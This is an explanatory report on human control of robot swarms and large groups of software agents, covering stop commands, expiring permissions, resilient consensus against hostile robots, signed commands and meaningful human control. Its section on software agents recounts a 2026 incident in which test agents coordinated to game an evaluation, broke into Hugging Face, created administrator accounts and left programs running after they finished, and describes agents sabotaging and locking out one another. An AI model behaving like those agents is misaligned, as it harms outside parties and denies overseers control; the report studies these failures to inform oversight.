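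In the asteroid mission, however, the signal would have come from another machine. A reply from Earth could take more than 40 minutes, so people could not have renewed the permission every few seconds. The arrangement would have let the swarm remove its faulty members, but it would not have let a person stop the swarm. To let a person do that, the renewals have to depend on the operator, and software must not send them automatically after the operator has left the room.

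The length of the permission is a compromise. Take 1,000 drones that receive 60% of messages, with a renewal every half second:

- If the permission lasts 5 seconds, a drone stops after missing about ten renewals in a row. Over an hour, this would wrongly stop more than a third of the swarm.
- If it lasts 10 seconds, there would be about one wrongful stop in 21 hours of flying. But a drone moving at 20 metres a second could travel 200 metres after its last renewal, instead of 100.

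Like the broadcast figures, these assume that messages are lost independently. When a hill or a jammer blocks many messages together, the broadcast leaves robots running that should have stopped, whereas the expiring permission stops robots that could have carried on. Stopping robots unnecessarily is usually the better error, provided that their safe state is actually safe. If the safe state is landing on the spot, for example, a jammer can bring the whole swarm down over a town.

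This method also works less well in larger swarms. In the 32-by-32 grid, a renewal sent from one corner takes 31 seconds to reach the opposite corner. If permissions expire 10 seconds after the operator issues them, drones more than 20 hops away never receive a valid one. A 60-second permission would reach every drone in time, but a drone could then fly 1,200 metres after the operator sends the last renewal. Each renewal must also carry its time of issue, or robots could keep one another running by passing around an old renewal after the operator had stopped sending new ones.

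The permission can cover only some of a robot's actions. A drone that loses contact could lose its authority to attack, follow people or enter new areas, but keep its authority to avoid collisions and fly home. Jamming could still end the mission, but the drones would not have to either crash or keep attacking. For a search far from people, the permission might reasonably last for many minutes. For weapons, it is hard to justify a permission that lasts after the operator's knowledge of the target is out of date.

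### Limits before launch, and interception

Limits set before launch work without a communication link. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source platform for drone swarms, gives every drone a safety program that lands it if it leaves a set zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. The flight controller also lands the drone when its battery is low. Each drone checks its own limits, so the method works as well for 1,000 drones as for ten.

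However, the operator has to choose the limits before knowing what will happen. A swarm permitted to search a district for an hour can do a lot of harm there in that time. Battery life also limits how long a drone can operate, but only loosely. A drone with 20 minutes of power left can fly 24 kilometres at 20 metres a second.

If other methods fail, people can try to capture, disable or shoot down the robots. The effort grows with the number of robots. A team that disables one every ten seconds needs almost three hours for 1,000, and if it misses one in ten, 100 are still running after the first pass. Weapons that damage electronics over a wide area could be faster, although Verbruggen points out that decentralized swarms withstand electromagnetic weapons better than centralized ones. People may also have to stop nearly all of the robots to end the mission, since the remaining robots take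 over the work of those that are lost.

### What field trials have measured

No published field trial seems to have measured how long a large swarm takes to stop on command, or what share of its robots do. The OFFSET exercises came closest in size. Taranta and colleagues flew and drove 174 vehicles, with an emergency stop available for the drones, but they reported the ground searched and the objects found, not a timed stop. In the other OFFSET swarm, the commander recalled failing drones late, about six minutes after launch. That was an accident in one shift, so it is weak evidence of the usual delay, but it shows that a real recall can take much longer than the seconds in these calculations.

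The best measurements come from a test in which Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every place it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If its box overlapped with another drone's, it braked. The researchers then deliberately commanded all eight drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 collisions the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened, and avoided every one.

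This is good evidence that drones can stop themselves quickly when each one can recognise the danger. It doesn't test a stop command, which has to work even when the robots detect nothing wrong. The method also depends on messages getting through, because a drone that doesn't receive its neighbour's box won't brake to avoid it.

Trials of this kind are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling swarms and similar topics, and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and only 1% used more than three drones. A useful test of stopping a swarm would place some robots behind buildings, let the swarm reassign its tasks, and record when the last robot reached a safe state. An average time would not be enough, because some messages can arrive much later than others. In one set of flights by Phillips and colleagues, messages took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds on average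 to arrive, but in another set the slowest took 2.8 seconds.

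## What if some robots or commands are hostile?

Steering and stopping a swarm depend on robots passing on accurate information and on commands coming from the operator. Researchers call a robot that misleads others "Byzantine", whether an attacker has taken it over or it has broken down. A stuck compass and a deliberate lie can produce the same message, so "hostile" covers both here. Swarms cope well with failures that don't affect other robots' behaviour. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* warns that this tolerance may not extend to robots that disrupt the others.

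### One stubborn robot

*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) points out that under plain consensus, a single robot that never changes its value draws all the others to that value. In the earlier example, robots A, B and C stand in a row with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and they settle on 40 if all of them keep averaging. If C's compass jams and always reads 90, A and B move to 10 and 40, then to 20 and 47, and eventually to 90.

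A legitimate leader steers the swarm in the same way. A and B can't tell whether C is holding its value because an operator chose it, an attacker chose it, or the compass broke. Any rule that protects followers from stubborn robots will therefore also affect how they respond to leaders.

Adding leaders doesn't solve the problem. A follower that senses two leaders at 1 and one hostile robot at 0 settles at 2/3. With more leaders it would settle closer to 1, but a more extreme false value could cancel out their influence.

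### Discarding extreme values

Resilient consensus limits this damage by making each robot ignore its most extreme neighbours. The best-known method is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2013. Engineers first choose a number F, the most hostile neighbours that any robot should have to tolerate. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, set out the steps that each robot then repeats:

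1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It moves to a weighted average of whatever is left, including its own value.

Suppose F is 1, a robot's value is 40, its honest neighbours report 10, 35, 50 and 60, and a hostile neighbour reports 1,000. A plain average of all six values is 199. With the filter, the robot discards 1,000 and 10, and the average of the rest is 46.

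If the hostile robot reports 55 instead, the honest robot discards 60 and 10 and moves to 45. It uses the false value, but this does little harm because 55 lies between honest values. As long as no honest robot has more than F hostile neighbours, the honest robots never leave the range of their own starting values. Hostile robots can still influence where in that range the swarm ends up, which matters if the honest starting values are far apart.

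The robots don't have to work out which neighbour is lying, but they also discard honest values, such as the 10 in the example. In a sparse network, this can prevent agreement. For example, the left half of the 32-by-32 grid of drones might start at 0 and the right half at 1. Each drone along the dividing line has only one neighbour in the other half, so if F is 1, it discards that neighbour's value. The halves never agree, even though 32 links join them and none of the drones is hostile. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a similar example to show that even highly connected networks can fail to reach agreement.

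### How many links the filter needs

A swarm that filters its messages should therefore be judged by its robustness rather than its connectivity. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside its own group. The grid is only 1-robust, because no drone in either half has more than one neighbour in the other.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the filter works against up to F hostile neighbours per robot if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust. To see why, suppose a group of robots all have the lowest value in the swarm. If one of them has 2F + 1 neighbours with higher values, it discards F of those values and keeps F + 1. At most F of its neighbours are hostile, so at least one value it keeps is honest and pulls it towards the rest of the swarm. Some 2F-robust networks fail to agree, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic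 Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), so engineers can't safely relax this condition in general.

*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) derives the fewest links that an r-robust graph can have. The table applies these results to r = 2F + 1. Its last column gives a simple lower limit for 1,000 robots, based only on the number of neighbours each robot must have, so the real requirement may be higher.

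| F | Neighbours per robot, at least | Smallest possible swarm | Links in that swarm, at least | Links among 1,000 robots, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 165 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 21 | 41 | 630 | 10,500 |

Without the filter, 999 links are enough to connect 1,000 robots. Robots with short-range radios can get more neighbours only by staying closer together, so an order to spread out makes the swarm easier to mislead as well as to split.

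Larger swarms also tend to need a larger F. Suppose 1% of the robots are hostile, scattered at random, and each robot has 20 neighbours. In a swarm of 1,000, about 17 honest robots would have two or more hostile neighbours, so an F of 1 would be too low. An F of 3 would usually be enough. But attackers might well capture robots that are close together, and then even 3 could be too low.

An operator also can't easily check whether a swarm is robust enough. Software can calculate connectivity quickly, but *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that verifying robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph.

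### When the filter rejects the operator

The filter can also block the operator. Suppose F is 1, and a robot at 0 has two neighbours at 0 and a leader at 1. The leader's value is the only one above the robot's own, so the robot discards it and stays at 0, however long the leader stays at 1. If a second leader at 1 comes within range, the robot discards one of the two leaders' values and averages the other with the three zeros, so it moves to 0.25 and keeps rising.

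Usevitch and Panagou prove that an operator needs at least F + 1 leaders to bring the swarm to any chosen value. With F or fewer, a swarm that has settled on one value will never leave it, even if no robot is hostile, because every follower discards every leader's value.

The leaders' positions matter as much as their number. If F is 1 and each follower can sense only one leader, a settled swarm will ignore every leader, even if there are a hundred. The results on control energy favoured spreading leaders through the network, but with the filter, spreading them too thinly leaves the operator with no influence. Leaders would have to work in groups, with at least F + 1 near the same follower.

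### How many leaders are enough?

F + 1 leaders are enough only if the operator can trust all of them and the graph carries their influence to the rest of the swarm. Usevitch and Panagou call a leader trusted if it is secured well enough to assume that nobody can compromise it. If attackers might capture leaders, their guarantee requires at least 2F + 1. Some follower must then have 2F + 1 leaders as neighbours, so that even if F of them are hostile, the follower can't discard all F + 1 honest ones. If F is 3, the operator needs four trusted leaders or seven ordinary ones.

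These minimums don't depend on the size of the swarm, but the links between followers also matter. For ordinary leaders, a simple procedure can check these links. It marks all the leaders, then repeatedly marks any follower with at least 2F + 1 marked neighbours. If every follower ends up marked, the leaders can steer the whole swarm as long as no honest robot has more than F hostile neighbours. This check is fast, unlike the general test for robustness.

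Usevitch and Panagou simulated 30 robots with seven leaders and an F of 3. Three of the leaders turned hostile, but the followers still reached the value set by the other four, even though that value was outside the range of the followers' starting values. The followers couldn't tell which neighbours were leaders and which were hostile. However, each robot received messages from 15 others, half the swarm, which would be hard to arrange for 1,000 robots with short-range radios.

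*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2019) covers networks whose links change during the run. Each robot remembers the latest value it received from each neighbour over a fixed period, and the graph only has to be robust when all the links from that period are combined. The proof assumes the leaders hold their value steady for long enough, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps changing the command.

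The paper also shows that if there are more hostile robots than the engineers planned for, a group of them in suitable positions can send the same false value and draw all the honest robots to it, just as leaders would. A graph that spreads the operator's influence well can also spread the influence of captured robots. The researchers left open how to find all the groups with this power, and an engineer would need to identify those groups to decide which robots to protect best.

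### Steering only part of the swarm

Real swarms will often have too few links for any of these guarantees. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs*, propose a way to keep control of the well-connected part. Before each update, the robots run the marking procedure themselves. Marked followers apply the filter and move. The other followers, which are poorly connected, keep their values and send nothing, so they can't pass on misleading values.

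The researchers simulated three leaders, six followers and one hostile robot, with links that kept changing. The followers failed to track the leaders with either the ordinary filter or the version that remembers recent values. With the new method, three of the six followers tracked the leaders. The other three did not, but they stayed within the range of the honest robots' values, so the hostile robot couldn't pull them outside it.

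A hostile robot can also lie about whether it is marked. In another simulation, three followers tracked the leaders when the hostile robot always reported being unmarked, and five did when it always reported being marked. So the operator may not know in advance how much of the swarm will respond. These simulations are very small, but holding still is a reasonable default for a robot that can't verify what it receives, at least if it is somewhere safe.

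### Proving who sent a command

The filter treats a command as one more value from an unknown neighbour, whereas authentication lets a robot check who sent it. In the simplest arrangement, the operator and all the robots share one secret key, which they use to create and check a code attached to each message. Anyone who extracts the key from one captured robot can forge commands to all the others. This risk grows with the size of the swarm because the key can be stolen from any robot.

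Digital signatures avoid this weakness. The operator signs commands with a private key that never leaves the control station, and the robots carry a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. An attacker who captures a robot therefore can't use it to forge the operator's commands. The captured robot can still withhold a signed command instead of relaying it, but if it alters the command, the other robots can detect the change.

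Signed commands can also resolve the conflict with the filter. Robots could obey a command with a valid signature from the operator even if only one neighbour passes it on, and filter only the values they exchange among themselves. Signatures don't help if the operator steers by driving a leader that the others follow by watching it move, because a movement can't carry a signature.

Robots need individual keys to authenticate messages to one another. If every pair of robots shared a separate secret key, a swarm of 1,000 would need 499,500 keys. With digital signatures, each robot needs only its own public and private key, but it must be able to check which public keys belong to the swarm. When someone captures a robot, the operator has to tell all the others to stop accepting its key, and that message can fail to arrive for the same reasons as a stop command.

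Individual keys also make it harder for one robot to pose as many, if the owner issues the keys and robots can't create their own. According to Strobel and colleagues, the filter fails when a robot forges identities this way, because one hostile robot can then appear to be more than F neighbours.

Stop commands need particular care because anyone who can forge one can disable the swarm. But if the checks are too strict, robots might reject a genuine stop command because their list of keys is out of date. One compromise is a separate key that authorises only stopping. The operator could share it with safety staff without letting them steer the swarm, and anyone who stole it could stop the swarm but not redirect it.

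If a swarm needs expiring permissions to keep running, forged renewals are more dangerous than forged stop commands. A forged stop ends the mission, but forged renewals could keep the swarm running after the operator has tried to stop it. Renewals therefore need at least as much protection as stop commands.

### Shared ledgers

A valid signature proves which robot sent a reading, but the reading may still be false. To deal with false readings, some researchers have robots record signed reports in a blockchain, a shared ledger copied on every robot. Each block of entries is linked to the one before, so old entries are hard to change unnoticed. The ledger can also store programs, called smart contracts, that process the entries by the same rules on every robot.

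Strobel and colleagues tested this in simulations in which robots drove over black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones. A smart contract combined their readings and limited the influence of hostile robots. The paper reports that the ledger also prevented attacks with forged identities.

The ledger grew to an average of 6.8 megabytes, which many research robots can store. Communication is a greater problem for large swarms, because each robot needs a copy of every entry. An entry takes about 150 bytes, so if each of 1,000 robots adds one every second, every robot must receive 150 kilobytes a second. One entry a minute would reduce that to 2.5 kilobytes a second, but the information would be much less current.

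A split swarm can also produce two versions of the ledger. In the system Strobel and colleagues used, robots that meet again keep the version that took more computing work and discard the other. Entries that appear only in the discarded version go back into a queue. An operator's command could therefore take effect in one part of the swarm and later be removed from the ledger, so a ledger is a poor way to deliver an urgent order.

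### Voting robots out

A later system from the same research group required each robot to deposit tokens to submit an estimate. A robot earned tokens only if its estimate was close to the swarm's shared one, so a robot that kept lying eventually ran out. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues tested that system's filter in a swarm that robots could join during the run. The swarm began with eight robots, and 25% of the tiles were white.

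When all eight original robots were honest, the swarm reached the right answer even though a robot that always reported 0% joined every two minutes. When half of the original robots were deceptive, the swarm failed even though every newcomer was honest. The deceptive robots had pulled the shared estimate towards zero, and the filter accepted only reports within 10 percentage points of that estimate, so it rejected correct reports of about 25%. A lone leader with a new command faces the same problem, since the filter accepts or rejects a value based on how closely it matches the others. Robots that knew the limit could also keep their false reports just inside it.

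Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot submits a list of suspects about every eight minutes, or when the smart contract prompts it, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Each robot keeps its method of choosing suspects private, which makes the method harder to evade. A new robot can join only when another is removed, and it can't vote until it has submitted a set number of valid estimates.

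Requiring ten valid estimates instead of one led the swarm to remove fewer honest robots by mistake and catch at least as large a share of the deceptive ones. Deceptive robots whose reports stayed close to the average remained difficult to detect. In simulations that started with such robots, they still made up about a third of the swarm. The team also demonstrated the system on real robots in a one-square-metre arena.

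Voting protects the swarm only while honest robots hold most of the votes. If hostile robots submit half of the lists and agree on their targets, they can remove honest members. Even an honest majority could vote out the operator's leader if that leader reports something the others can't confirm. To keep a person in charge, engineers would have to let the operator's signed commands override the vote. They would also have to exempt urgent orders from voting, because votes can be eight minutes apart.

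## Do the same limits hold for large groups of software agents?

A language model can run as an agent that receives a task, writes out its reasoning, runs commands and reads the results, sometimes for days. Many such agents working at once have a lot in common with a robot swarm. Each acts on the limited text it has read so far, messages from other agents change what it does next, and there may be nobody directing the whole group.

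Software agents have no bodies, so they can't collide or fall, and radio range doesn't limit their communication. Any agents that can open the same file can exchange messages through it. An order might need 62 hops to cross a grid of 1,024 drones, but 1,024 software agents with a shared file are all one hop apart. Robots that carry language models on board are still limited by radio range.

Software agents also run on shared computers, which can give them channels that nobody planned. Many are copies of one model, so they tend to make the same choices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. In another, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Identical robots, by contrast,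 have different positions and sensor readings that make them act differently.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

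OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages in an internal service for installing software. One asked for help there on 8 July, and 53 agents posted almost 1,200 messages within three hours.

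About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the answers, but assumed that the scoring software would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Nobody commanded the group, but some agents became coordinators. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. It influenced the others much as a leader robot does, but without an operator steering it.

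On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. This looks like the abrupt pattern changes in simulated flocks, but this is only an analogy, because nobody has measured the conditions under which a group of software agents changes its behavior.

OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents were signing their messages by 13 July. The signatures could prove which agent had sent an order, but not that the agent had the authority to give it.

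METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and some of those agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the explanation of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did.

### What the overseers saw

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The table draws on the technical report by OpenAI and on METR's account.

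| Date (2026) | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaced the software service, which also erased the board. |
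| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents built a new board the next day. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in. |

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company also had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June the staff who followed up an alert let the test continue.

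Most of the attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

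### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

The agents in the July incident were cheating, but a team can also produce unsafe results when every member does its assigned job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In each team, one agent acted as project manager, splitting the job into eight parts and giving one to each of the eight coding agents. These were centrally planned teams rather than swarms, but each coder was responsible for only a small part of the job.

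In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

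Software from teams of agents using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software from a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither how a model behaves on its own nor its results on one team task can predict how a team will do on another.

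Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole. When they found that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Averaged across the models, a single agent's software scored 24 points higher on safety than a team's. The difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

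This is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, but for the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model. The researchers also used a language model to label the behaviours and gave it each run's final result beforehand. This could have influenced the labels, even though the researchers instructed the model to rely only on quoted evidence.

### Agents that serve different people

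The coders shared one goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same limited resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared a team of these agents with a single agent that served everybody. The scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

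| Setting and measure | Team, Opus 5 | One agent, Opus 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 | One agent, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue: share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

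The computing budget gives some direct evidence about the effect of team size. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the number of active agents rose slightly, from about three to four. The larger teams had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

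Letting agents send messages did not always help. In the clinic, for four of the five models, agents that could share patient notes but not send messages did as well as or better than agents that could do both.

### Comparing the levers

Each of the main ways to control a robot swarm has a rough equivalent for software agents, though the evidence is much better for some of these parallels than for others.

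| For robots | For software agents | What the parallel rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Leader robot | Coordinating agent | Experiments with both, but the mathematics of leader robots carries over only by analogy |
| Parameter | Written instructions | Experiments show that instructions can work, but text is only loosely like a numerical setting |
| Stop command | Withdrawing computing power or credentials | One incident and the way the systems are built, with no controlled trial |
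| Expiring permission | Credentials and computing budgets that run out | Mostly analogy |

**Coordinating agents.** In the sepsis task, giving one coder responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any file raised teams' safety scores by an average of 26 points. In the computing-budget task, adding an agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. When the researchers also told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

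A coordinator doesn't always help. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, naming one of them chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad either way. In the group-order task, letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better than running the task again. These results suggest a coordinator helps when nobody is setting priorities or checking the work as a whole, but not when the agents lack the skill for the job or act before reading their messages.

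A coordinating agent can send each follower its own instruction, so it can make interchangeable followers do different things, which a single leader robot cannot do. Nobody has derived limits for coordinating agents similar to those for leader robots.

In the clinic, written instructions telling every agent to book urgent patients that day, and to act on information from any caller, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. The single agent's rate was 84%. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

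For the sepsis teams, a written safety specification raised scores by 15 points but did not make the agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious. Combining the specification with a safety lead worked best, raising scores by 32 points. Group chat and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

An instruction also has no effect until an agent reads it. In at least 94% of cases in the group orders, the person's request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Rerunning failed Opus 5 orders fixed 46% of them, while software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%. An operator of software agents can therefore have the platform enforce a rule instead of asking each agent to follow it, which is similar to setting limits before launch.

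### Stopping agents on one company's computers

A language-model agent can't take another step unless a computer runs the model. If one company hosts all the agents, it can stop them by switching off that computation, without any agent having to receive or obey an order. Hills, dead zones and slow relays can't block or delay the shutdown. The agents don't need a safe place to land, although stopping one halfway through changing a database could still do damage.

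The sudden end of so many agents on 12 July suggests how fast such a stop can be, even if nobody intended it. But OpenAI's own shutdown shows that switching off the computation was easier than the steps before it. A host first has to know that something is wrong, decide to stop it and have a complete list of what is running. Eleven days passed between the first request for help on the new board and the alert that led OpenAI to act, and the company needed ten more to find and shut down the last version of the model.

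Other agents can also use what a stopped agent leaves behind, much as robots take over the work of one that has stopped. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger computing budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Some agents had also set up programs to send information to the board after the agents had finished. Stopping the group therefore also means ending those programs and clearing the shared storage. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

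Withdrawing credentials is a narrower measure. When Hugging Face cancelled the keys the agents had been using, the agents lost access to its systems but kept running. Some waited for access to return, and one considered making a new key to replace an expired one. Expiring credentials therefore work like an expiring permission only if agents need a person to renew them. Computing budgets set a firmer limit, but some budgets in these tests were large enough for agents to run for many days.

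Making each agent willing to stop may not be enough. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even when each agent in it does. Cutting off the agents' computation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on their cooperation.

### Agents with many owners

Even in July, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know they were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but it could only lock the agents out, not switch them off.

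When agents are spread over many owners, no single company can stop the whole group. Suppose the agents run on 20 companies' computers, and each company independently has a 90% chance of cutting off its own within an hour. The chance that all 20 succeed is 12%. If the agents use a model that anyone can download, its developer can't switch off the copies either. These conclusions are inferred from how the systems work, since no one has published a test of stopping a large group across many owners. Governments have begun to study such groups. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework written for the Australian government on agents deployed across organisational boundaries.

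The other means of control weaken too. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when different people's agents share a workspace, nobody can count on a lead agent or common instructions. Such workspaces already exist. For example, several people's agents can add items to the same DoorDash food order.

Owners may also give their agents incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out of the computer. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. Robots that average their neighbours' headings would have settled on a direction in between, but the agents couldn't average programming languages. When one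 agent won by locking out its rivals, no person had chosen which agent should win.

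## Does any of this amount to meaningful human control?

A person can launch a thousand robots or software agents without choosing what they end up doing together. Meaningful human control is the standard for judging whether somebody still understood and directed the result and can answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on British weapons policy by the campaign group Article 36. Most of the debate since then has been about weapons, and it has not produced an agreed definition. Some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that commanders can follow the existing laws of war. Others want it to be an additional legal requirement, which could rule out a weapon that already complies with those laws.

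### What makes control meaningful

Horowitz and Scharre discuss a case in which control is plainly not meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target. After comparing this with the ways armies already use weapons, they propose three elements of meaningful control:

- The operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon.
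- The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and the operator has the training to do so.

None of these requires the operator to be able to recall the weapon. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see relies on sensors to find the target and a computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre consider this pilot to be in control even if no one can recall the missile, because a trained pilot understands what it will do.

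The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Its two conditions are tracking and tracing, which Anthony Longo applies to drone swarms in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it, including changes in their instructions. Tracing means at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what harm it may cause.

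Suppose a swarm is searching a town for ammunition stores when the commander learns that one building has become a hospital. The commander marks the building on a map. If the drones then keep away from it, the swarm is tracking the commander's reasons, but if half of them have broken away and miss the update, that half is no longer tracking those reasons. A swarm that splits, ignores its leaders or misses a stop command can therefore fail this condition even when its operator has done everything right.

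Horowitz and Scharre's elements mostly concern a person's decision, while the philosophers' conditions concern how people and machines work together. The philosophers' conditions suit swarms better because no person decides most of what the members do, though they are also harder to check. A commander can produce orders and training records, but only tests can show how a swarm would have responded to a reason that never arose.

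Neither account requires a person to direct every drone. Longo would let a swarm navigate, map and search by itself, as long as people and institutions control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally important classifications. They should also be able to intervene where feasible and review the mission afterwards.

### A harm that no single rule produces

Both accounts are harder to apply when a harmful act results from several rules working together. In an invented example, a swarm of attack drones is looking for tanks, and each drone follows three rules:

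- It uses its own camera to estimate how likely an object is to be a tank.
- It combines this estimate with its neighbours' estimates, treating each one as independent evidence.
- It attacks only if the combined estimate is at least 90%.

Suppose a bus is standing in smoke, and every drone that looks at it estimates a 60% chance that it is a tank, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If tanks and buses are equally common, each further estimate multiplies the odds by 1.5.

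| Drones looking at the bus | Combined odds of a tank | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

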